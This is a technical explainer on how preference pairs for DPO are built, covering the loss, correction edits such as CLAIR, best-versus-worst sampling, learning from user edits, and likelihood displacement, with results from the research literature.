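# Building preference pairs for DPO: corrected answers, best-versus-worst sampling, and superficial cues

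## How DPO learns from a pair of answers

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons between answers. Each training example, called a *preference pair*, consists of a prompt and two answers, the better one marked chosen and the worse one marked rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

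A developer can build preference pairs for DPO by correcting one of the model's own answers and pairing the correction with the original, or by sampling many answers to the same prompt and pairing the best with the worst. How the chosen and rejected answers differ depends on the method, and DPO trains the model on all of those differences, including ones nobody meant to teach.

### Why train on comparisons

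A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. Much of that text is material developers would not want the model to repeat. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes so that it can fix them, but not make them itself.

The most direct remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people or stronger models write good answers and the model learns to imitate them token by token. But good demonstrations are expensive, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an excellent one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that comparisons, unlike demonstrations, work on whole answers and show the model what to avoid as well as what to prefer.

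Before DPO, learning from comparisons took two steps. The developer first fitted a reward model, a separate network that gives every answer a score. The usual assumption here is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 in which the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their scores $r$:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

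The second step was reinforcement learning. The language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusted the language model towards higher scores. A penalty kept the language model close to its starting point, since a reward model is only accurate on answers like those it was trained on. This works, but the developer has to train several networks, keep sampling answers during training, and manage a process that is often unstable.

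### The loss and its gradient

DPO gets rid of the separate reward model with some algebra. The reinforcement learning step looks for a model $\pi$ that earns high reward without straying far from a starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and a number $\beta$ sets the price of straying. That problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

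In words: take the starting model, multiply the probability of each answer by a factor that grows with its reward, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which makes it far too expensive to compute. Now turn the equation round to get the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

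The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the awkward term cancels. What is left involves only probabilities that the language model can supply, and the developer can fit the model straight to the comparisons. The loss for one pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

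and training minimises its average over all the pairs. The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (w for "winning") and $y_l$ the rejected one (l for "losing").
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before DPO. Usually this is the model that came out of SFT.
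- $\Delta(y)$, the logarithm of $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is the answer's log-ratio. It is zero if the answer is as probable as before, positive if it has become more probable and negative if less.
- $\beta$ times the log-ratio is the answer's *implicit reward*, the score that the language model in effect assigns to it.
- The whole expression inside $\sigma$ is the *margin*: the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one.

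The smaller $\beta$ is, the further the model can move from the reference model, because the log-ratios must change more to produce a given margin.

Writing $m$ for the margin, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training steps against this gradient, so each update raises the log-probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ approaches 1 when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order by a wide margin, and shrinks towards 0 as the margin in favour of the chosen answer grows, so pairs that the model still gets wrong count the most. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model could degenerate.

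In the original tests, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the two-step method. In one test, GPT-4 compared summaries from models trained to summarise Reddit posts with summaries written by people. It preferred the DPO model's summary about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting.

### A worked example

In this example, $\beta = 0.1$. Before the first update, the model and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

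Suppose that after some training the chosen answer has a log-ratio of +2, so it is about 7.4 times as probable as it was before training. The rejected answer has a log-ratio of −3, so it is about a twentieth as probable as it was. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.3, and the margin is 0.5. The loss is $-\log \sigma(0.5)$, about 0.47, and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.5)$, about 0.38.

Now suppose the log-ratios are −1 and −6 instead.

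| State of the model | Chosen log-ratio | Rejected log-ratio | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Chosen up, rejected down | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Both down | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The last two rows have the same loss, although in the last one the chosen answer has dropped to about 37% of its original probability. The loss depends only on the margin, which can grow because the chosen answer's probability rises, the rejected one's falls, or both fall and the rejected one's falls faster. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) explains this for speech models trained with the same loss. The drop in the chosen answer's probability is called likelihood displacement, and some kinds of pair are more likely to cause it than others.

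### What the loss leaves out

The judge (the person, language model or reward model that ranks the answers) may have good reasons for a choice, but the loss doesn't include them. If the chosen answer is more accurate but also longer and has a bulleted list, then raising the probability of long answers with lists widens the margin, just as raising the probability of accurate answers does. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, describe this as a credit assignment problem, because the more ways two answers differ, the harder it is to tell which difference led to the preference. A *cue* is a property that predicts the choice but isn't part of the intended preference.

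The preference label also doesn't record how much better the chosen answer is. An answer that fixes a clumsy phrase gets the same "chosen" label as one that corrects a dangerous drug dose. The gradient weight varies from pair to pair, but it depends on how well the model already separates the two answers, not on how strongly the judge preferred one.

The loss also doesn't measure whether either answer is good. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues imagine a dataset whose chosen answers tend to score 8 out of 10 and whose rejected answers score 6. A model that already writes answers worth 9 could get worse if training made the chosen ones more likely. The worry is realistic because models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they were training, wrote about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

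Pairs of weak answers can still help. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) filtered UltraFeedback to leave only answers from models weaker than the ones they wanted to improve. SFT on the chosen answers lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1. DPO on the same chosen answers, each paired with an even weaker rejected answer, raised the average slightly, from 63.9 to 64.5, which is 8.4 points above the SFT result.

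In a toy experiment from the same paper, Geng and colleagues isolated the effect using a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, whose answers averaged 5.9 bold section headings. They trained it with DPO on pairs whose chosen answer had three headings and whose rejected answer had two. Both counts are below the model's original average, and SFT on the three-heading answers lowered that average to 4.4. DPO raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The model had learned to add headings, and none of the pairs set an upper limit. DPO with the labels swapped lowered the average to 1.1, and DPO on pairs with three headings in each answer left it nearly unchanged at 6.1.

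Theory explains the last of those results neatly. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, worked out which model minimises the loss over a whole dataset. Write $\pi_w$ for the distribution of chosen answers and $\pi_l$ for that of rejected answers; then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y \mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

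If the two distributions are the same, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the best model is the reference model. The proof assumes that the two answers in a pair are drawn independently. That is false when one is an edited copy of the other, so the formula is only a guide for corrected answers.

Pan and colleagues conclude from their theory and experiments that the quality of the chosen answers matters most, and they think it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than the answers it trains on. That is hard to reconcile with the 81-heading result. The disagreement may partly be about which range of answer quality is being considered, because Geng and colleagues also find that the chosen answers can't be much worse than what the model already writes. Above that threshold, the gap between the two answers matters most. On either account, the model can learn only from the differences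 between the two answers, so it learns nothing from a pair that doesn't differ.

### Two ways to make the difference

One approach is to control how the two answers differ. The developer samples an answer from the model and gives it to a *reviser*, a person or a stronger model, who improves it while changing as little as possible. The original becomes the rejected answer, and the result is a *correction edit*. In an example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, Llama-3-8B-Instruct counts two Parisian restaurants in a table that lists three. The reviser, GPT-4 Turbo, corrects the count, polishes some of the wording and keeps the outline. Because most of the text is the same in both answers, the correction should make up a large part of what the model can learn from the pair.

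The other approach is *best-versus-worst sampling*, in which the developer samples several answers to one prompt from the model, has a judge score them, and pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) samples five reports per prompt and keeps a pair only if the best scores at least 4 and the worst at most 3. Nobody has to write or edit anything, but because the two answers are separate attempts at the prompt, they can differ in many ways besides the one the score measures.

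The recipes also differ in where the answers come from. Answers sampled from the model in training are *on-policy* ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model), and answers from other models or from people are *off-policy*. In best-versus-worst sampling, both answers are on-policy if the developer samples them from the model that is about to be trained. A correction edit pairs an on-policy rejected answer with a hybrid chosen answer, which is mostly the model's own wording plus the reviser's changes. The original DPO recipe samples both answers from the reference model, though Rafailov and colleagues expected that developers would often reuse public datasets instead. When the model that produced the data is unavailable, they suggest first fine-tuning on the chosen answers to get a reference model that assigns such text a higher probability.

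### Where DPO stands now

Lambert divides training after pretraining into SFT, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's maths answers or runs its code. DPO is a form of preference tuning. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons DPO has lasted: it needs less compute than methods that keep sampling from the model, it works where no program can check the answer, and it gives later reinforcement learning a better starting point than SFT alone does.

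The Allen Institute for AI led the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models trained with all three stages in that order. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports scores after each stage. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, DPO raised the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 75.8 to 81.9, and reinforcement learning raised it to 83.5. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, DPO lowered the score from 83.9 to 80.6, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 89.0. A large model wrote every chosen answer in the DPO pairs and a much smaller one from the same family wrote every rejected answer, with no judge, so the method differs from both recipes above. More SFT on the same chosen answers made the model worse.

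Other developers also use a DPO stage but change its details. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on Olmo 3's preference data with $\beta = 5$, fifty times the value in the worked example. *Limite 1B* (2026) also uses 5, but its loss divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer. An average per token is much smaller than a sum over hundreds of tokens, so $\beta$ values from the two versions of the loss aren't comparable. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) dropped the separate SFT stage after finding that it quickly weakened the model's general ability, and ran two rounds of DPO as a low-compute warm-up for reinforcement learning. OpenAI sells DPO as a fine-tuning service, which *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) used on GPT-4.1 mini.

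Developers working on agents or on reasoning tasks with checkable answers now often skip preference tuning and go straight from an instruction-tuned model to reinforcement learning, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining.

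## Making the chosen answer by correcting the rejected one

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues worked out a detailed recipe for making correction edits, which they call Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR).

### The CLAIR procedure

Write $M$ for the model that the developer wants to train. Then

$$y_l = M(x), \qquad y_w = \text{Reviser}(x, y_l)$$

In practice there are four steps:

1. Sample one answer per prompt from the model. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback.
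2. Give the prompt and the answer to the reviser, GPT-4 Turbo. Its instructions cast it as a teacher who must "minimally improve a student's answer" by making it clearer, more correct and more engaging. It has to reason about what to improve before it writes, copy every part that it doesn't correct, and avoid any hint that the result is a revision.
3. Throw out the failures: revisions in the wrong format, and revisions much longer or shorter than the original, which mostly appeared when GPT-4 Turbo had misunderstood the task. About 29,000 pairs survived.
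4. Label the revision chosen and the original rejected.

Without the rule against hinting at a revision, some chosen answers might contain a phrase like "the corrected version", which no rejected answer would have, and DPO would teach the model to write it.

No judge compares the two answers in step 4, so the label is correct only if the reviser improved the answer. If the reviser made it worse, the pair trains the model to prefer the worse answer.

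In the Paris restaurant example, the revision corrects the count, which anyone can check against the table, and also polishes the wording elsewhere. The reviser was following the instructions, which ask for clearer and more engaging answers as well as more correct ones. But the polish is noise to a developer who only wants to teach accurate counting, though useful to one who also wants livelier prose.

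### Why fewer differences should help

Correction edits are meant to ease the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of telling which differences between two answers led to the preference. Two answers written separately differ in many ways unrelated to the preference. When a reviser changes only what needs improving, there are fewer differences and most of them are improvements, so more of what the model learns is what the developer meant to teach.

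Copied text does drop out of the loss, at least partly. A language model computes the log-probability of an answer by adding up one term per token, each depending on the text before it:

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

If a revision first differs from the original at token 41, the terms for the first 40 tokens are identical in both answers and cancel when DPO subtracts one log-ratio from the other. After that, the terms for words that both answers share cancel only approximately, because those words follow different text.

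Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, which deals with models that describe images, are more precise about the irrelevant differences. They split the difference between two answers into three parts:

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

Here $Y_p$ is the behaviour that people actually prefer, such as describing only what is in the picture. $Y_s$ is shallow bias, such as a word that happens to appear more often in chosen answers, and the model learns something wrong from it. $Y_n$ is the ordinary variation between two ways of saying the same thing. It doesn't push the model in any particular direction, but it slows learning, so the developer needs more pairs. Yu and colleagues argue that corrections remove both the bias and the variation.

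That claim seems too strong where bias is concerned. The few differences between the two answers may still be irrelevant, and a reviser that makes the same needless change to every answer creates a new bias. Results from training on CLAIR pairs are also mixed and depend heavily on the loss.

Corrections have another advantage that doesn't depend on the number of differences. A ranking can only pick the better of two existing answers, and both may be wrong. Yu and colleagues give the example of a clock in a photo. A judge can rank two descriptions of the scene even if neither gives the right time, but a reviser has to write the right time down.

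### How small the edits really are

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used two measures to check how similar the two answers in each pair were. Token overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. Edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one answer into the other. For example, if each word counts as a token, "Two restaurants are in Paris" and "Three restaurants are in Paris" share four of six distinct tokens, an overlap of 67%. Their edit distance is four, because turning "Two" into "Three" takes four edits.

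They measured CLAIR against three other datasets built on the same prompts:

| How the pair came about | Token overlap (%) | Edit distance (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo revises the model's answer (CLAIR) | 43.1 | 1,108 |
| The model answers twice and GPT-4 Turbo picks the better answer | 39.1 | 1,258 |
| Other models answer, with judgements taken from UltraFeedback | 18.1 | 1,203 |
| GPT-4 Turbo writes a fresh answer, paired with the model's own | 24.4 | 1,607 |

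CLAIR scores best on both measures, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues say it does so by a wide margin. On token overlap, that is true only against the last two rows. Two ordinary samples from the same model are nearly as similar as an answer and its revision, with a gap of four percentage points in overlap and 150 characters, or about 12%, in edit distance. GPT-4 Turbo was told to make minimal changes, but its revisions still differ from the original answers by 1,108 characters, or roughly 180 English words.

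Both measures are also crude. Token overlap ignores order, so moving a paragraph from the top to the bottom doesn't change it. Edit distance isn't adjusted for length, so two short, dissimilar answers can have a smaller edit distance than two long, similar ones. Neither measure distinguishes a correction from a rewording, and the most important change in the Paris answer may be one of the smallest.

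Counting edits by the reason for them would be more informative. In *Actionable Feedback*, a study of how clinicians edit AI-drafted notes, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) count *atomic edits*, the smallest changes that each come from a single intention. Changing a heading and two sentences to correct the number of restaurants would be one atomic edit, and an unrelated change of tone would be another.

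Edits can be much smaller than CLAIR's. The annotators in *RLHF-V* corrected only the passages that misdescribed the picture, an average of 2.65 in an answer of about 64 words. The answers were short, and the annotators' instructions covered only one kind of fault. A reviser asked to make an answer "more engaging" can change far more.

### Who does the revising

**A stronger model.** A model such as GPT-4 Turbo can revise tens of thousands of answers without human labour. But its revisions also add knowledge that the model in training lacks, so an improvement after training might come from that knowledge and not from the similarity of the two answers. To separate these explanations, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues included the fresh GPT-4 Turbo answers, where the stronger model also writes every chosen answer but doesn't start from the original.

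A model can also correct its own answers. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model already trained to be helpful answers a prompt, criticises its answer under one of 16 written principles about harmlessness, and then rewrites it. The cycle can repeat, though the benefit of later rounds was less obvious to the researchers. When it revises, the model has a finished answer to inspect and a principle that wasn't in the original prompt, which helps explain how it can fix its own mistakes.

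Anthropic used the revisions for SFT, not as preference pairs. Pairing them with the original answers takes no extra work, since both already exist. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a LessWrong post, does this for DPO, following Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs*. As written, the post labels the initial answer preferred and the revised one rejected. This is presumably a writing mistake, but the same mistake in code would train the model to be more harmful.

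Meta added an editing step when collecting preference data for Llama 3. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), paid annotators compared answers from two different models, rated how strongly they preferred one, and could then improve the preferred answer by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it try again. Some prompts therefore have three answers, with the edited one ranked first, the chosen one second, and the rejected one third.

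Only the edited answer and the one it came from form a correction pair. The edited answer and the rejected one came from separate attempts, so they differ in all the ways separate attempts usually do, as well as in the edits. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think Meta was mainly trying to widen the gap in quality. Meta also discarded "samples with similar responses", and if that means similar wording, the filter would have removed the smallest corrections. It isn't public whether Llama 4 used the same step. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and describe their training data, found only a vague sentence about data collection in Llama 4's model card.

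The *RLHF-V* annotators had a narrower job. Yu and colleagues trained an image model called Muffin on 1,400 of their corrected answers. On a test with 146 prompts, 74.7% of the original model's answers contained something that wasn't in the picture. Fine-tuning on an existing set of human-labelled questions about images lowered that to 65.1%, and adding the corrections lowered it by about the same amount again, to 55.5%.

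Yu and colleagues also changed the loss so that each corrected token counted five times as much as a copied one. The figure with plain DPO was 57.5%, a difference of three answers out of 146, so the corrections seem to matter much more than the weighting. Yu and colleagues report that 200 corrected answers worked about as well as roughly 2,200 ranked pairs. But the ranked pairs came from another project with different prompts and answers, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing.

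In *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), one group wrote feedback on an answer and another group edited the answer to fit the feedback. The resulting dataset has 14,461 edited answers. Early on, some editors ignored the feedback and changed whatever they thought needed changing. Those edits shortened the answers by 122 characters on average, probably in part because deleting text is easier than writing it.

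On average, good edits lengthened answers to general questions by 34 characters and code by 782, or about a third. Wang and colleagues think the editors were adding comments to the code and handling more special cases.

People who use an AI system to draft emails, code or medical notes often fix the draft before they use it. Each fix leaves behind a prompt, an original and a corrected version, at no cost to the developer. Users also have a reason to correct the draft carefully, because they need the result.

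Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, asked whether DPO is a sound way to learn from such data. The two answers aren't independent, which breaks an assumption behind much of the theory. Their replacement is an assumption about users. Write $q(y' \mid x, y)$ for the probability that a user turns draft $y$ into $y'$, and $\pi^*$ for the ideal model, which keeps expected editing low without straying far from the reference model. They assume that

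$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^*(y' \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}$$

The assumption is that the better $y'$ is than $y$, the more often users turn $y$ into $y'$ rather than the reverse. The paper derives the Bradley–Terry formula from this, with the expected amount of editing as a negative score, and so justifies the DPO loss. The assumption is strong. It can hold if some users change a correct "three" to a wrong "two", but it fails for a user who only ever corrects "two" to "three".

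They then tested several training methods with a language model playing the user. The simulated user had hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a formal greeting, and edited drafts written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to match them. A "strong" user applied every preference at once and a "weak" user only some of them, but the final test always used a strong user. The score is the edit distance divided by the draft's length, so lower is better.

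| Training method | Summaries, strong user | Summaries, weak user | Emails, strong user | Emails, weak user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on the edited drafts | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO plus an SFT term | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

DPO did well on emails. On summaries with a strong user, it did worse than no training, but adding an SFT term to the loss gave the best result in that setting. Both DPO and the combined method produced models that tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, so Misra and colleagues had to trim the repetition before scoring. The weak-user results show why someone might still prefer DPO to SFT on partial fixes, since a half-corrected draft is a poor example to imitate but is still better than the original.

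Real users know things that the model was never told, which creates a problem that simulated users don't. Jeong and colleagues studied 30,000 consultations in which a commercial product had drafted the notes, and estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contain at least one change with no basis in the model's input. A doctor might add a test result that arrived later. This improves the note, but a model can only learn to imitate the edit by making up test results.

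To measure the harm from training on raw edits, they had GPT-5.5 simulate clinicians' edits to summaries of hospital stays, using content from summaries that real clinicians had written. SFT on these edits made the models' summaries cover more of what clinicians would include, but less faithful to the records. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 3.39 to 1.94 on a scale of 1 to 5. Nurse practitioners who compared summaries for ten patients found the version from the model without SFT better grounded in eight cases.

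Jeong and colleagues then used GPT-5.5 to find and undo the unsupported edits. A model trained on the filtered edits wrote summaries at least as well grounded as the untrained model's in nine cases out of ten, and it kept most of the gain in coverage. But on one set of 150 edits, the filter's judgments of which were supported matched clinicians' only 78% of the time.

These experiments used SFT, but there is no reason to think DPO would be safer. If a correction added an unsupported test result, that result would be one of the few differences between the two answers, so DPO would directly push the model towards including such results.

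### Damaging a good answer instead

The methods described so far involve *editing up*, or repairing a flawed answer. A developer can also *edit down* by damaging a good answer. The original is then the chosen answer and the damaged copy is the rejected one.

*Subtle Errors in Reasoning* (2024) describes a way to do this for mathematics. The model solves a problem several times, and the developer then prompts it to introduce small errors into the steps of a correct solution by replacing, swapping or deleting parts of them. An edit-distance filter selects pairs by how similar the two solutions are. The method suits mathematics because almost any change to a number or symbol makes a correct step wrong, so it is fairly safe to label the altered solution as the rejected one.

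*A Modular Approach for Clinical SLMs Driven by Synthetic Data* (2025) uses the idea on a larger scale. GPT-4o wrote a "marginally wrong" version of each good answer in a set of about 131,000 clinical examples, with the type of error picked at random from a list of twelve. Some are errors of substance, such as factual mistakes or flawed logic, and others are faults of style or spelling. The list includes both excessive length and excessive brevity, which should make it harder for the model to learn simply that longer or shorter answers are better.

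Adding errors to a correct answer takes less skill than correcting a wrong one. It also keeps the chosen answer on-policy when the model itself wrote that answer. But the developer has to guess which errors are worth teaching against. For example, a modern language model rarely misspells a word, so it learns little from a misspelled rejected answer. Correcting the model's own wrong answers starts from mistakes it really makes.

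### What corrections cost

When someone else corrects a model's answer, the model would have been unlikely to write the chosen answer itself. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that, on 100 CLAIR pairs held out from training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct assigned a high probability to its own original answers and a low one to the revisions, even though the two shared much of their text. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a few unexpected words are enough to make the whole answer improbable.

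DPO doesn't have to close that gap. Suppose the revision starts with a log-probability 50 lower than the original's. With $\beta = 0.1$, a shift of 5 in the revision's favour produces a margin of 0.5, but its log-probability is still 45 lower. Something like this happened with CLAIR, where the margins favoured the revisions after training but the models still gave the originals a higher probability.

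Revisers also make mistakes, especially weak ones. *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested self-revision in small models whose tendency to refuse harmful requests had been removed. Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to identify their answers as harmful, and some of their critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful content. Llama-3.1 often identified the problem but added a warning and left the content in place. A pair built from such a revision would mark a harmful answer as chosen.

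Other errors matter little in a single answer but become serious when thousands of answers contain them. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) had Llama 3-8B revise its own answers, then trained it on the revisions with SFT, followed by DPO on separately sampled pairs. The final model sometimes ended an answer by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in many of the revisions and recommends cleaning the revisions before training.

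The last drawback is that a revision stays close to the original, so the pair carries no information about answers that take a different approach. If the model has organised an essay badly or picked the wrong method for a proof, small repairs won't produce a good answer. Wang and colleagues excluded answers that most annotators found perfectly helpful, because there was nothing to fix, and answers that most found unhelpful, because those needed rewriting from scratch.

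On hard prompts, however, revision can supply good answers that sampling misses. While preparing SFT data for Llama 3, Meta at first kept only sampled coding answers with a perfect score for correctness and style. Benchmark results got worse, mainly because the filter had removed many of the difficult prompts. Meta then revised answers to some of the hardest prompts until they passed.

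## Why DPO can make both answers less likely when they are nearly the same

The main technical objection to correction edits is that training on nearly identical answers can cause likelihood displacement, where the chosen answer becomes less likely along with the rejected one. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, so the probability these two lose goes to other answers, which nobody has judged.

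### One changed word, token by token

The link to close edits comes from *Smaug* (2024), in which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues saw the chosen answer's log-probability fall during DPO when the edit distance between the two answers was small. They explained it with a theory of answers that differ in a single token. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, took the theory further by working out what happens at each position. In one of their examples, the model labels the sentiment of a tweet:

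- Chosen: "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement."
- Rejected: "It has a negative sentiment based on my judgement."

**Before the changed word**, the copied text cancels, so "It has a" contributes nothing to the gradient.

**At the changed word**, DPO raises "positive" and lowers "negative", as the developer intended.

The problem arises **after the changed word**. DPO pushes "sentiment" up where it follows "positive" and down where it follows "negative". The model processes these two contexts in nearly the same way because they are so alike, so each push affects both. Which push is stronger depends on the model's confidence. Raising the log-probability of a token with probability $p$ pushes its logit (raw score) up in proportion to $1-p$, so the push is weaker where the model is already confident.

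Suppose "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after "positive" in the preferred answer and 0.8 after "negative" in the rejected one. The upward push from the preferred answer is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and the downward push from the rejected answer is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so "sentiment" becomes less likely in both answers.

Each shared word becomes only slightly less likely. If the two contexts share one set of logits and only one other word competes with "sentiment", the log-probability of "sentiment" after "positive" falls by 0.02 times the step size. If "positive" starts with probability 0.6 and "negative" with 0.4, the log-probability of "positive" rises by 0.8 times the step size. It would take more than 40 shared words like "sentiment" to cancel that gain, and a longer shared ending would make the whole chosen answer less likely.

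This explanation depends on the model being more confident about the shared words when they follow the chosen word, an assumption Yuan and colleagues take from *Smaug*. That is plausible after a correct step in a calculation, but there is no obvious reason for "sentiment" to be easier to predict after "positive" than after "negative". When the assumption fails, the shared words can become more likely instead.

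To test the theory, Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a very small model from 2019, on versions of the sentiment task with different amounts of shared text. The chosen answer became more likely only when each answer was a single word. It became less likely when both answers had the same ending after the word that differed, and its probability fell more with the longer ending.

They also derived a condition for whole answers. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. After one small step of training,

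$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \approx C\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w \cdot g_l\big)$$

$$\text{change in } \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \approx C\,\big(g_w \cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

where $C$ is a positive number. The chosen answer becomes less likely when $g_w \cdot g_l$ is larger than $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$. Shared words push the product up, because their gradients point in nearly the same direction. If the product is larger than $\lVert g_l\rVert^2$ instead, both answers become *more* likely, which is a problem for a developer who wants to suppress the rejected one.

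In the GPT-2 runs, however, the measured gradients never crossed the threshold for either the short or the long ending, yet the chosen answer still became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suspect the approximation is too loose. The experiment therefore supports the theory's prediction about longer endings better than the exact condition.

### Similarity inside the model

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Unintentional Unalignment* that it is better to compare the model's internal representations of two answers than to compare their text, as edit distance does. At each position, a language model turns the text so far into a vector called a hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary also has its own vector, called an unembedding, and the token's logit is the inner product of the two vectors.

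They began with a case that has no shared ending at all. They trained three models with DPO on a single prompt, a statement to agree or disagree with, where each answer was one token. The chosen token's probability fell in every run. These figures show the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
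|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of "No", but also "Yes" |

Razin and colleagues call displacement *benign* when the answers that become more likely are as good as the chosen one, and *catastrophic* when they are much worse. In the first row, it makes little difference whether the model writes "Yes" or "yes". In the last row, training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes".

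This can happen because DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so the subtraction removes much of it, and the remainder can point towards an unrelated or opposite word. Yuan and colleagues had proved that the chosen answer becomes more likely when both answers are single tokens, but their proof assumes that the hidden embeddings are fixed and only the last layer is trained.

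For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived the *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) score. Let $S_w$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $S_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_w, S_l\rangle - \lVert S_w\rVert^2$$

and a higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The derivation treats hidden embeddings as if training could change each one freely, which is a simplification.

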